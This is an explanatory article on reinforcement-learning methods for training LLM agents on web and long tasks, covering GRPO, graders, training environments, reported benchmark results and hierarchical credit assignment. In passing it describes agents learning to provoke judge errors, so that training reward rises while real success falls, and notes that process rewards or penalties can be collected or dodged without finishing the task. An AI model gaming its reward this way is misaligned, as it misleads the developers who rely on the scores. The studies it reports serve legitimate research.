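The ratio $\rho$ compares the token's probability under the new weights with its probability when the agent made the run. The advantage $A$ measures how much better things went than expected. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ with the nearer end of that range.

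Suppose the model clicked on Friday with probability 0.30, the click has a positive advantage, and $\varepsilon = 0.2$. The objective rises with the click's probability until the probability reaches 0.36, where the ratio is 1.2. Above 0.36 the objective is flat, so this run gives no reason to raise the probability further. If the advantage is negative, the objective rises as the probability falls to 0.24 and is flat below that. A few lucky or unlucky runs therefore cannot move the policy far in one round.

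PPO usually estimates the advantage with a critic, a second network that learns to predict the return. The critic uses memory and computation, and its estimates aren't very useful until it has learned the value of half-finished bookings.

### GRPO

Group-relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek and removes the critic. The current policy attempts the same task $G$ times, and the other attempts show what return to expect. If attempt $i$ earns reward $R_i$, its advantage is

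$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\ldots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\ldots,R_G)}$$

Every token that the model wrote during attempt $i$ gets this same advantage, whichever turn it belongs to. In Yang and colleagues' version for agents, training then maximises

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\ \sum_{t=0}^{T_i-1}\ \frac{1}{n_{i,t}}\sum_{k=1}^{n_{i,t}} \min\big(\rho_{i,t,k}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t,k},\,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,A_i\big)$$

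$T_i$ is the number of turns in attempt $i$, and $n_{i,t}$ is the number of tokens the model wrote in turn $t$. The innermost sum covers only the model's own tokens, so it excludes tool output. The rest is PPO's clipped objective, with clipping limits of 0.2 below 1 and 0.28 above it.

An earlier version of GRPO for agents divided the training signal from each attempt by its number of turns. Yang and colleagues dropped this division because it weakened the signal from long runs, which harder tasks tend to need. They also left out the penalty that many versions of GRPO include for drifting from the starting model.

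Take again the four attempts at the ticket task that earned 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25. Their standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75^2 + 3\times 0.25^2}{4}} = \sqrt{0.1875} = 0.433$$

The successful attempt has an advantage of $0.75/0.433 = 1.73$, and each failed one has $-0.25/0.433 = -0.58$. At the first update every ratio equals 1, so the gradient has the same form as in REINFORCE, with weights of 1.73 and −0.58 instead of 0.75 and −0.25. If the successful attempt opened a page it didn't need, the click that opened it also gets an advantage of 1.73. Assigning credit to individual turns is a separate problem that matters more as tasks get longer.

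Dividing by the standard deviation makes rare results count for more. If a share $p$ of the attempts succeeds, each success has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each failure has an advantage of $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. If one attempt in ten succeeds, its advantage is 3, but if five in ten succeed, each has an advantage of 1.

As with REINFORCE, the agent learns nothing if all four attempts fail, because every advantage is 0. It also learns nothing if all four succeed. (Programs add a tiny number to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.) If the agent solves a task with probability $p$, a group of four attempts includes both successes and failures with probability $1 - p^4 - (1-p)^4$. That is 87.5% when $p = 0.5$, but only about 4% when $p$ is 0.01 or 0.99. If the agent solves a task once in a hundred attempts, it learns nothing from about 24 groups in 25, although each takes as much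 browser time as any other.

Yang and colleagues discard groups of attempts that all get the same reward. This concentrates training on tasks the agent can solve, but not yet reliably, and the selection of tasks changes automatically as the agent improves. The filter also removes many groups in which every attempt failed only because a website was down. In the Apple project *Weblica*, Kar, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) likewise collect more runs than they need and keep the groups with mixed rewards.

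### The supervised warm start

Developers often use supervised fine-tuning to raise a model's success rate before reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues had a much larger model attempt thousands of web tasks, selected 412 short successful runs on 70 websites, and trained their small model to imitate them. Reinforcement learning after this fine-tuning improved success on the hardest tasks in Online-Mind2Web by 22.3 percentage points, compared with only 2.3 points when it started from the base model. This is consistent with the fact that a group of attempts provides no learning signal when all of them fail.

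A model that first imitated 1,900 less carefully selected runs started fairly strong, but its progress soon levelled off and it finished below the model that had imitated 412. Yang and colleagues suspect that heavy imitation leaves a policy less able to change, though they did not test this directly. A warm start is also not strictly necessary, since Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *AgentGym-RL*, trained agents by reinforcement learning alone.

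### Where agents practise

GRPO attributes any difference in reward between attempts to what the agent did, which makes sense only if all the attempts start from the same situation. If the agent really bought the Leeds ticket four times, each purchase might use up one of the cheap seats and change the situation for the next attempt. Somebody would also have to pay for the tickets.

Researchers can avoid this by hosting websites themselves. WebArena, the best-known example, has 812 tasks on five websites, according to *DynaWeb* (2026). The sites cover shopping, discussion forums, software collaboration and content management. Xi and colleagues added a function that resets every server after each run. Two other systems, WebRL and WebAgent-R1, also trained text-based agents on self-hosted sites. According to Yang and colleagues, WebRL uses a curriculum and a specially trained judge model, while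 WebAgent-R1 starts with supervised training, then uses multi-turn GRPO with rule-based rewards.

Five websites offer little variety, so in 2026 several groups used coding agents to build copies of commercial sites. In *Mage-VL-Cowork*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) rebuild a site's pages from snapshots of its page structure, styles and logos, fill a database from public sources, and redirect the site's address to a program on the local machine. Their work extends *WebHarbor* (2026), a collection of 153 such environments. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026) uses a similar method, in which the coding agent also writes the scripts that start and reset each copy.

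In *CUA-Gym*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) built 94 mock web applications with help from Alibaba's Qwen team. One agent writes a specification from research and screenshots, a second writes the application, and a third tries every button and reports faults until the application matches the specification. The training program can load any starting data, so the same mail application can open with an empty inbox for one task and a large backlog for another.

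Copies are particularly useful for tasks like buying the ticket. *Fara-1.5* (2026) describes six synthetic sites for tasks that require a log-in, change stored data or end in an irreversible action. The agent can buy tickets there repeatedly because the program resets the database between runs. However, the agent doesn't encounter conditions that the copy leaves out. Wang and colleagues list log-in procedures, outside services, network delays, rate limits and rare server errors among what is missing from their mock sites.

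A cheaper way to get variety is to record real websites and play them back. Kar and colleagues store everything a site sends during a visit, then serve the stored responses during training. Many requests contain a timestamp or session code that changes between visits, so a simple lookup finds no match. Their software compares visits to find the parts that vary, then ignores those parts when matching requests. This produced 15,600 cached environments, but it works only for sites that give stable recordings, and tasks that change stored data are hard to capture.

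Kar and colleagues therefore also had a coding agent invent about 2,800 websites. These respond to an action in 50 to 150 milliseconds, compared with about 1.5 seconds before, and training ran 30% to 40% faster overall. *MintAct* (2026) reports reinforcement learning on a similar scale, with around 16,300 tasks in 3,348 generated environments.

Wang and colleagues consider real websites unsuitable for this kind of training because programs cannot inspect or reset them. Yang and colleagues did train on real websites, but had to cope with pop-ups, redirects, bot detection, blocked pages and network failures. They built software that retries failed page loads and separates the website's faults from the agent's. Training on real websites also affects the people who run them.

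### How a run gets its score

The natural grader for the train ticket task is a program that checks the final state. It would look in the booking database for exactly one one-way ticket from Leeds to York, on the right Friday, at the lowest fare, arriving before ten.

Writing such checks by hand for thousands of tasks takes too long, so Wang and colleagues divide the work between two coding agents. One builds the starting state and an example of a correct final state. The other writes the check from the task description and the two states, without access to the first agent's scripts. When a single agent did both jobs, its check tended to retrace how it had built the final state instead of testing whether the task was complete. Each check is a program that gives a score between 0 and 1, with partial credit for completing parts of the task.

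A check of the final state does not show how the agent got there. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their check gives the same result for a clean edit and a destructive series of steps that ends in the same state. Similarly, an agent that bought and cancelled three wrong tickets before buying the right one would pass a check that covered only current bookings.

Unit tests are a ready-made way to grade programming tasks. They are small programs that check whether code behaves as it should. Wang and Ammanabrolu use these tests for agents that repair bugs and add features in existing software projects.

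Many web tasks have no database that the researchers can read, or no single right answer, so developers have another model judge the run. Yang and colleagues give OpenAI's GPT-4.1 the instruction, the final answer, recent screenshots and a record of the agent's actions. A run gets a positive reward only if the judge accepts it and the agent's responses follow the required format. A run with repeated format errors gets a negative reward, and every other run gets 0.

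One training run needed 43,200 of these judgements and cost about $545. To save money, the researchers trained their own judge, a model with 8 billion parameters (adjustable weights), on 12,500 of GPT-4.1's judgements. It agreed with GPT-4.1 on 89.8% of 500 new runs, and agents trained with it did about as well on average as those trained with GPT-4.1. But the 89.8% only measures agreement with GPT-4.1, which may itself be wrong. Kar and colleagues compared their judge, GPT-4o, with people and found 88% agreement.

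An error rate of about one in eight can matter a lot within a small group. If the judge wrongly accepts one of the three failed ticket runs, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1. Buying a Saturday ticket is then reinforced as strongly as buying the correct one. Random errors like this mostly slow learning, but errors that an agent can learn to provoke are worse, because training makes them more frequent. When Yang and colleagues used an off-the-shelf 8-billion-parameter model as the judge, the training reward rose while the success rate in independent tests fell well below that of the other agents.

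### What open studies have found

The table gives results from five studies that published their methods. The tests differ in difficulty, so the scores are comparable only within a row.

| Study | Model | Practised on | Tested on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | WebArena sites | WebArena | 9.8% | 26.0% |
| Wang and Ammanabrolu | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Text adventures | New text adventures | 17% | 88% |
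| Kar and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B | Cached and invented sites | Online-Mind2Web | 28.6% | 39.2% |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-4B | Live websites | Online-Mind2Web | 32.0% | 67.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3.5-397B | Mock web and real desktop applications | OSWorld-Verified | 62.2% | 72.6% |

Xi and colleagues' best agent scored 26%, above GPT-4o (16%) but below OpenAI's o3 (34%). Plain training brought their model to 22%, and raising the limit on turns in stages added the other four points. (One sentence in the paper gives 16% for plain training, but the results by category add up to 22%.) The category results are consistent with a test of only 50 tasks, in which case four points amount to two tasks.

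Xi and colleagues have clearer evidence for the staged limit from a separate experiment on search tasks. When the agent was allowed ten turns from the start, rewards rose quickly and then collapsed. With five turns, training was stable but rewards levelled off. Raising the limit in stages led to higher final rewards than either fixed limit. They also found much larger gains in simulated worlds with clear rules than on websites. In a simulator for science experiments, the score rose from 1.5 to 50.5.

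Wang and Ammanabrolu used small text worlds instead of websites, which let them vary one thing at a time. The 88% figure is for quests that take four steps in a world with two rooms and three objects. With four times as many rooms and objects, the trained model reached 51%, up from 3%. Allowing more steps during training also helped. The small model learned to solve 55% of the four-step quests with six steps and 73% with eight. On programming tasks, a larger model gained nothing from training with ten tool calls per attempt, but improved from 4% to 22% with forty.

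Yang and colleagues measured the effects of imitation and reinforcement learning separately on live websites. On Online-Mind2Web, imitation raised their model's score from 32.0% to 47.0%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 67.0%. The far larger model that supplied the demonstrations scored 63.7%. With 300 tasks, a gap of about three points could be chance, but the smaller model at least matched the larger one. The main stage of training used 2,200 tasks, about 54,000 runs and 300 hours on Nvidia's B200 chips. The scores also depend on a commercial browser service that solves CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep programs out.

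The table doesn't show whether live websites are better for training than copies. Kar and colleagues' agent scored only 39.2% on the same test, but the two projects also used different base models, demonstrations and ways of managing the agent's memory, any of which could have affected the scores. Nobody has run the comparison with everything else held equal.

Wang and colleagues offer some evidence that practice on mock sites carries over to other sites. On WebArena, whose sites were not among the 94, their larger model improved from 54.0% to 56.0% and a smaller one from 40.8% to 44.5%. The gains were much larger on OSWorld-Verified, a test of tasks in ordinary desktop programs, which the researchers had included in training. They ran the largest experiments only once, so part of the difference may be noise. The smaller model scored 54.5% on OSWorld-Verified before training, about 53% after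 the warm start, and 62.1% after reinforcement learning, so the improvement came from the reinforcement learning.

The agents trained by Yang and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues both became quicker without any reward for speed. Yang and colleagues' agent went from 14.0 turns per task to 8.9. Wang and colleagues' agent began to put several actions into one turn, which shortened its runs by 33% to 45%. It combined actions in predictable sequences, such as opening a menu and choosing an item, but not when it needed to see the result of one action before taking the next. Wang and colleagues attribute this change to the step limit. An attempt that runs out of steps fails, so faster attempts do better within their group. The limit therefore has part of the effect of a discount factor, which in textbook reinforcement learning favors faster solutions by making later rewards count for less.

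Supervised training alone can also improve a model. *BrowserForge* (2026) reports that training a 9-billion-parameter model to imitate 20,000 recorded runs raised its score on Online-Mind2Web from 29.3% to 38.0%. That is slightly higher than the 36.7% scored by GUI-Libra-8B, which had been trained with reinforcement learning one step at a time on recorded data.

### Current scores and what companies disclose

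*CUA-Master* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 80.2% on OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use, for a model with 27 billion parameters. In May 2026, Wang and colleagues listed scores of 78.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 78.0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on the same test. Computer use is still not a solved problem, since the *CUA-Master* model scores only 36.9% on the newer OSWorld 2.0. Yu and colleagues attribute its gains mainly to better data, so the result is not clear evidence for reinforcement learning. The training tasks come from instructional videos, and the system looks for new tasks where the current model is weak.

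*BrowserForge* lists a score of 78.7% on Online-Mind2Web for Navigator, a commercial web agent from Yutori, while Kar and colleagues list 64.7% for an agent of the same name. Neither source explains the gap, which may come from different versions or different judges.

Companies say much less than academic groups about how they train such agents. Yang and colleagues describe the leading systems as largely proprietary, with closed training data and methods. *BrowserForge* lists the amount of training data behind OpenAI's Operator as undisclosed. The Chinese company ByteDance has been more open about UI-TARS-2. Its report describes multi-turn PPO in a computer sandbox with several kinds of grader, but according to Yang and colleagues, the company did not release the weights, data or code. Outsiders can measure how well these agents perform, but they cannot tell how much of that performance comes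 from reinforcement learning or which graders shaped it.

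## How are agents trained on long tasks and on plans with several levels?

GRPO gives every turn of an attempt the same advantage. That may be good enough for a six-click booking, but many agents now work on much longer tasks. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, reports that agent runs typically take 10 to more than 100 turns and often use 100,000 to 500,000 tokens. In one project, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per programming task.

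Some researchers keep a single level of decisions and try to estimate more precisely what each turn contributed. Others split decisions into levels, so that one high-level choice covers many low-level ones.

### Why one final reward says so little

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of ruining its task on each turn, and every run lasts 100 turns. It succeeds in $0.99^{100}$, or 37%, of its runs. A failed run contains 1.6 ruinous turns on average, so about 98 of its 100 turns are fine. GRPO lowers the probability of the agent's actions on all 100 turns. Averaging over many runs corrects this, but the number of runs needed grows quickly with the length of the task.

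The REINFORCE estimate from a single run shows why:

$$\hat g = (G-b)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$$

Each gradient term in the sum has a mean of zero and is uncorrelated with the others, so their variances add up. If no single action has much influence on the return $G$, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat g)\approx \mathrm{Var}(G)\cdot T\cdot v$$

where $v$ is the average squared size of one term. With the same spread of returns, a run of 100 turns gives an estimate with ten times the variance of a run of ten turns. An agent would need about ten times as many runs for the same precision. Each run is also ten times as long, so it would need about a hundred times as many turns in the environment.

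A more direct way to measure a turn's contribution is to go back and try something else. Zhang defines the credit of an action $a$ as the difference it makes compared with a reference action $a'$ from the same state:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\text{run with } a) - R(\text{run with } a') \mid \text{same state before the turn}\big]$$

If a program can restore the exact state, it can try both actions and let the same policy finish each run. The average difference between the runs is then an unbiased estimate of $\Delta$. This takes a lot of computation, because every turn needs several extra runs. On a live railway website it is usually impossible, because outsiders cannot reset the servers. Giving the model the same text again does not restore seats that have since sold out.

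Without restoring the state, it may be impossible to tell from a log whether an action helped or hurt. Zhang proves this with a small example, which translates to a booking page with two buttons, A and B. A banner that the log leaves out shows the agent which button to click, and it names each one half the time. The agent always clicks the named button, and every run succeeds. On one possible site, B always works and A works only when the banner names it. On another, A always works and B works only when the banner names it. Both sites produce identical logs, but always clicking B instead of A raises the chance of success from 50% to 100% on the first site and lowers it from 100% to 50% on the second.

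### Comparing turns that start from the same state

Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, obtain some of these comparisons without any extra runs. When an agent attempts the same task several times, it often comes back to the same page, either in different attempts or by going round in circles within one attempt. Their method, GiGPO, finds these repeated states afterwards and compares what the agent did next:

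1. Run $N$ attempts at the same task from the same starting state, and compute GRPO's advantage $A^E$ for each whole attempt.
2. For each turn, compute the discounted return from that turn onward, $R_t=\sum_{k=t}^{T}\gamma^{k-t}r_k$.
3. Put all turns that began in the same state into one group, whichever attempt they came from.
4. Within each group, subtract the mean return from each $R_t$ to get a turn-level advantage $A^S$. Dividing by the standard deviation is optional.
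5. Combine $A^E$ and $A^S$ into the advantage used for training.

Feng and colleagues illustrate this with WebShop, a simulated online shop. In one attempt, the agent opens the wrong item from a page of search results, goes back to that page, opens the right item and buys it. In another, it reaches the same results page but clicks through to the next one and never finds the item.

With $\gamma=0.9$ and a reward of 1 on the purchase, the first click, on the wrong item, has a return of $0.9^3=0.729$, the click on the right item has 0.9, and the click on the next page has 0. The mean is 0.543, so the advantages are 0.186, 0.357 and −0.543. These rank the choices correctly, whereas GRPO would treat the two clicks in the successful attempt as equally good. But the wrong item still gets a positive advantage because the agent recovered from its mistake.

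GiGPO beat GRPO by more than 9 percentage points on WebShop and by more than 12 on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks that can take up to 50 steps. GiGPO's extra grouping added less than 0.002% to training time.

The method depends on states that repeat. A state that occurs only once forms a group of one, so its turn-level advantage is zero, leaving only the signal for the whole run. Web pages with changing text rarely repeat word for word, so *STAPO* (2026) groups free-text observations that are similar, even if they aren't identical.

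Looser matching is also more likely to group pages that look alike but represent different states, such as the payment pages for a Friday ticket and a Saturday ticket. The agent's actions on those pages would then get credit or blame for the date it chose earlier.

### Critics and process rewards

A learned critic doesn't need repeated states, because it can estimate the value of a page it has never seen. It provides a signal for each turn through the difference between the value before and after it:

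$$\delta_t = r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

Suppose the critic expects 60% of runs to succeed just before the agent picks a date, and 2% just after it picks Saturday. With $\gamma=1$, that turn gets $0.02-0.60=-0.58$, even if the run does not fail until twenty turns later. Developers usually add up these differences over later turns, with weights that shrink by a factor $\gamma\lambda$ each time:

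$$\hat A_t=\sum_{\ell\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^{\ell}\,\delta_{t+\ell}$$

This is called generalised advantage estimation. When $\lambda=0$, it relies entirely on the critic's next estimate. When $\lambda=1$, it uses the actual return minus the critic's estimate, which removes most of the critic's errors but brings back the noise from later turns.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) survey training methods in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* and find that most nevertheless do without a critic, and that nearly all assign credit from complete returns. They note that some researchers expect critics to help on long tasks.

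Developers can also reward individual steps instead of estimating their value from outcomes. These process rewards often come from a process reward model, a network that scores each step. Yang and colleagues describe how researchers got training data for these models in mathematics. Lightman and colleagues had people label every step of many solutions. Later groups replaced the people with automatic estimates, for example by having a model finish the solution several times from a given step and counting the correct answers. Another group found that these automatic labels were often worse than human ones, and kept only the labels on which two methods agreed.

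An agent's individual clicks are harder to check than lines of algebra. Opening a page of hotel offers, for example, may waste time or help find a combined fare. Of 42 methods that Zhang examined in detail, 32 were designed at least partly to cope with having no reliable way to check intermediate steps. Zhang treats critics, process reward models and judges as proxies until someone tests them against real continuations or interventions.

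Process rewards also carry a risk that critics don't, because they change what the agent is trained to maximise. The agent may collect these rewards without finishing the task, as with bonuses for subgoals, unless the designers make them potential-based.

### Lengthening the task in stages

None of these methods helps much if the agent never succeeds. If it gets each turn right with a probability of 0.9, it completes a five-turn task 59% of the time and a fifty-turn task 0.5% of the time. If attempts are sampled in groups of eight, about 98% of groups on the short task contain the mix of successes and failures that GRPO needs, but only 4% do on the long one.

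A curriculum starts with short tasks or a low turn limit and raises the limit as the agent improves. AgentGym-RL, for example, raised the limit in stages, which kept training stable on search tasks. By the time the agent reaches fifty-turn tasks, it may get each turn right 98% of the time and so succeed in about 36% of attempts. Rewards are then more frequent, but they still don't show which of the fifty turns mattered.

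### ArCHer: a critic for turns and a policy for tokens

Zhou, Zanette and colleagues (2024) designed *ArCHer*, an early hierarchical method for language-model agents, to avoid two problems with critics. When each token counts as an action, the critic has to propagate value back through thousands of tokens. On one of their tasks, an earlier method of this kind took more than ten days to converge, while imitating the best runs took less than a day. When a whole message counts as one action, there are too many possible messages to search for the best one.

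ArCHer therefore uses two decision processes, one inside the other. In the upper one, each action is a complete message, such as a search command, and the website responds to it. In the lower one, each action is a single token of that message. Training alternates between three updates:

- The critic moves $Q(s,a)$, its estimate for sending message $a$ in situation $s$, towards $r+\gamma V(s')$, where $s'$ is the situation after the reply.
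- It moves $V(s)$ towards the average $Q(s,a)$ over messages that the current policy would write.
- The policy changes along $A(s,a)\sum_i\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a^i\mid s,a^{<i})$, where $a^i$ is the $i$-th token and $A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$.

The first update can reuse data from old versions of the policy, which PPO discards. The last update does not require interacting with the website, because the critic can score newly written messages. The policy's training therefore resembles that of a chatbot, with the critic's long-term estimate in place of a reward model.

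In the options framework, each turn is an option whose policy writes the tokens, and the option ends when the policy chooses the token that ends the message. However, no higher-level policy chooses among these options. ArCHer shortens the chain of decisions from thousands of tokens to dozens of turns, but because each option lasts only one turn, it has no unit for a subgoal that takes several clicks, such as "find the Friday trains".

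Zhou and colleagues also prove that a token-level critic's worst-case error bound is larger by a factor of about $\gamma\sqrt L$, where $L$ is the maximum number of tokens in a message. With $\gamma=0.95$ and $L=64$, the factor is about 7.6. The proof compares upper bounds under certain assumptions, so the difference in practice may be smaller.

The researchers tested ArCHer on five tasks: a detective game, two versions of Twenty Questions, a city-guessing game, and WebShop. They mostly used GPT-2, a model with about 100 million parameters. ArCHer matched the best earlier method on the detective game and beat all earlier methods on the other four tasks. On WebShop, the trained GPT-2 outperformed the much larger GPT-3.5 under several prompting strategies. A version with 7 billion parameters learned faster on the easier form of Twenty Questions.

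In the full version of Twenty Questions, where an agent loses 1 point for each wrong question, ArCHer needed about a hundred times fewer samples than PPO. It reached an average return just above −17 with fewer than 1,000 samples, while PPO took more than 100,000. An agent that never finds the word scores −20, so the comparison concerns the early part of learning. It also combines the effect of ArCHer's two levels with the effect of reusing old data, which PPO could not do.

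Another experiment trained agents only on a fixed dataset of Twenty Questions games. Imitating all the games gave an average return of −16.8, and imitating only the best ones gave −15.4. ArCHer with an ordinary policy gradient did worse, scoring −20. Its policy moved towards messages that were not in the data. The critic could greatly overestimate the value of these messages, and there were no new games to correct its estimates. A version that stayed closer to the recorded messages scored −14.1.

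### HiPER: a subgoal that lasts for several turns

*HiPER* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds the longer-lasting units that ArCHer lacks. On every turn, a single language model writes KEEP or SWITCH, then the current subgoal, then an action. It copies the old subgoal if it wrote KEEP and writes a new one if it wrote SWITCH. In one household task, the agent chose the subgoal of finding and cooling a cup, kept it while checking three countertops, and switched once it had picked up a cup.

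The probability of what the model writes on a turn therefore splits into three factors:

$$\pi_\theta(q_t\mid s_t,o_{t-1})\;\cdot\;\pi_\theta(o_t\mid s_t)^{q_t}\;\cdot\;\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t,o_t)$$

Here $q_t$ is 1 for SWITCH and 0 for KEEP, $o_t$ is the subgoal, and $a_t$ is the action. The middle factor drops out when the model keeps its subgoal.

This fits the theory of options closely. A subgoal together with the actions that follow it forms an option, and the probability of writing SWITCH is the stopping rule. Unlike classical methods, which choose from a fixed list of options, this model can write any subgoal.

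HiPER computes a separate advantage for each of the three decisions, using a critic with two outputs. $V^{\text{high}}(s)$ is the expected return when the agent is about to choose a new subgoal, and $V^{\text{low}}(s,o)$ is the expected return while it pursues subgoal $o$. If a subgoal lasts from turn $b_k$ to just before turn $b_{k+1}$, the difference for choosing it is

$$\delta_k^{\text{high}}=\sum_{t=b_k}^{b_{k+1}-1}\gamma^{t-b_k}r_t+\gamma^{\,b_{k+1}-b_k}\,V^{\text{high}}(s_{b_{k+1}})-V^{\text{high}}(s_{b_k})$$

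The first two terms have the same form as Sutton and Barto's value of choosing an option. A run of fifty turns with six subgoals therefore has only six steps at this level.

The advantages for actions within a subgoal are computed from $V^{\text{low}}$, except that the last action uses $V^{\text{high}}$ at the next switch as its next value. Suppose the subgoal is to find the Friday trains, $\gamma=1$, and no reward arrives yet. Over four turns, $V^{\text{low}}$ is 0.5, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.75, and $V^{\text{high}}$ at the next switch is 0.8. The value fell to 0.3 when the agent picked Saturday and rose to 0.75 when it corrected the date. The differences for the four turns are 0.1, −0.3, 0.45 and 0.05. They add up to 0.3, which equals the gain for the whole subgoal if $V^{\text{high}}$ also started at 0.5.

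Peng and colleagues set $\lambda=0.95$, so later turns within the subgoal count almost fully. The Saturday click's advantage is then $-0.3+0.95\times0.45+0.95^2\times0.05=0.17$, which is positive because the agent repaired the mistake before the subgoal ended. Actions within a subgoal therefore share much of their credit, but events after the next switch affect that credit only through the critic's estimate.

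The third advantage is for the decision to keep or switch:

$$\hat A_t^{\text{switch}}=(q_t-\beta_t)\big(V^{\text{high}}(s_t)-V^{\text{low}}(s_t,o_{t-1})\big)$$

where $\beta_t$ is the probability of switching. If a fresh choice is worth 0.7, continuing is worth 0.4 and $\beta_t$ is 0.2, switching gets an advantage of 0.24 and keeping gets −0.06. This turns the 1999 rule for interrupting options into a training signal, since it favours dropping a subgoal when a new choice would be worth more.

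Peng and colleagues prove that, if the critic is exact, their low-level advantages vary no more than ordinary ones, and usually less. They tested the method on ALFWorld and WebShop with two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over three training runs. The GiGPO figures come from Feng and colleagues.

| Training method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | WebShop, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 7B |
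|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 5.5 | 14.1 | 19.5 |
| PPO | 68.2 | 51.5 | 82.8 | 68.7 |
| GRPO | 71.1 | 56.8 | 85.4 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO | 86.7 | 67.4 | 90.8 | 75.2 |
| HiPER | 95.3 | 71.4 | 97.4 | 83.3 |

HiPER's gains are largest on tasks with several dependent parts. When the agent had to find two objects and put both away, the larger model succeeded 95.5% of the time with HiPER and 79.2% with GiGPO. With HiPER, its overall success rate also passed 80% after about 50 training steps, compared with about 140 for PPO and GRPO. On WebShop, where each attempt lasts at most 15 steps, HiPER's lead over GiGPO with the smaller model is within the variation between training runs.

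Part of the improvement comes from asking the model to write subgoals rather than from the hierarchical advantages. When Peng and colleagues added this request to GiGPO training, the smaller model's score on ALFWorld rose from 86.7% to 91.1%. That gain is about half of HiPER's lead. The same change raised PPO's score from 68.2% to 81.3% but did not improve GRPO's.

HiPER also penalizes the agent each time it writes KEEP, to stop it from holding on to one subgoal for the whole task. The best penalty was 0.3, compared with a reward of 10 for success. Without the penalty, HiPER scored 76.6%, less than PPO with the same writing format, so the experiments do not show that hierarchical advantages help on their own. The penalty is not a potential-based bonus, so it could change which policy is best. For example, an agent could avoid it by writing SWITCH on every turn. But Peng and colleagues found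 that switching became more frequent early in training and then stabilized, with subgoals that lasted several turns.

The method also depends on a good critic. Pairing the smaller model with a critic a third of its size reduced overall success from 95.3% to 87.5%, and success on the two-object task from 91.3% to 39.3%. The larger model lost little with a smaller critic.

The written subgoals make runs easier to follow, but the reward depends only on the result, the format and the penalty for KEEP. Nothing in training checks whether the agent's actions work toward the subgoal it wrote.

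### Planning phrases and HICRA

ArCHer and HiPER build the levels into the training method. In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) looked for levels in models trained with ordinary GRPO on mathematics and visual reasoning. They divided each solution into planning tokens, which belong to phrases such as "let's try a different approach", and execution tokens, which are all the others, including arithmetic.

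To find the planning phrases automatically, the researchers collected three- to five-word phrases from correct solutions and grouped those with similar meanings. They kept the 20% of groups that appeared in the most solutions. Removing 30% of the phrases at random did not change the overall pattern.

Wang and colleagues report two overlapping phases of training across eight models. At first, the models quickly became more certain about execution tokens, which suggests they were learning to calculate reliably. Later, they used a wider variety of planning phrases, and their solutions became longer and more accurate. Wang and colleagues conclude that training first improves procedural skill and then strategic planning. GPT-4o's classification of failed solutions is consistent with this, because planning and strategy errors fell more than other errors.

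They then changed GRPO to favour planning tokens, in a method called HICRA. If $A$ is the usual advantage, without division by the standard deviation, a planning token gets

$$A^{\text{HICRA}}=A+\alpha\,|A|$$

with $\alpha=0.2$, and an execution token keeps $A$. With four attempts that earn 1, 0, 0 and 0, the planning tokens in the successful attempt get 0.90 instead of 0.75, and those in the failed ones get −0.20 instead of −0.25.

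Besides concentrating the learning signal, HICRA encourages planning phrases whether or not they help. If the same planning phrase appears once in each of the four attempts, its ordinary advantages add up to zero, as they should for a phrase that made no difference. Under HICRA they add up to $0.90-3\times0.20=0.30$.

HICRA still improved most scores. With Qwen3-4B-Instruct, accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 68.5% with GRPO to 73.1% with HICRA, and on the 2025 competition it rose from 60.0% to 65.1%. On a set of olympiad problems, it fell from 72.7% to 72.0%. With Llama-3.1-8B, scores rose on four tests and fell on two.

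The evidence for two phases is weaker than the evidence that scores improved. The first phase was short or absent in stronger models. Varied planning phrases increased alongside accuracy, which doesn't establish that one caused the other. These phrases are also only a rough sign of planning, because a model can write "let's try a different approach" and then repeat the same one. The models solved problems without acting on any website, and Wang and colleagues leave tool use for future work.

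### Subgoals inside the network

Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, looked for subgoals in a model's internal activations instead of its text. They trained small models from scratch to predict the next action of agents that had to visit coloured places in a certain order. Some agents moved through a grid world, and another was a simulated four-legged robot called an ant. The training data contained observations and actions, but no rewards or subgoal labels.

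The researchers could nevertheless read the current subgoal in the grid world from the activations with a simple linear classifier. Its accuracy improved towards the middle of the network and as the agent moved further towards its target. They could also set the subgoal. For each one, they trained a matrix $U$ that changes the activations $e$ at one layer:

$$e\leftarrow e+Ue$$

With this matrix in place, the model headed for the chosen colour and avoided walls. When the researchers applied the matrices one after another, the frozen model completed longer sequences than any in its training data, in orders that were not in that data.

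In that experiment, people supplied the subgoal labels and decided when to switch. Kobayashi and colleagues then trained a second network, the metacontroller, to do both without labels. It produces a controller and replaces it after a variable number of steps. Each controller serves as an option's policy, and a learned switching unit serves as the stopping rule.

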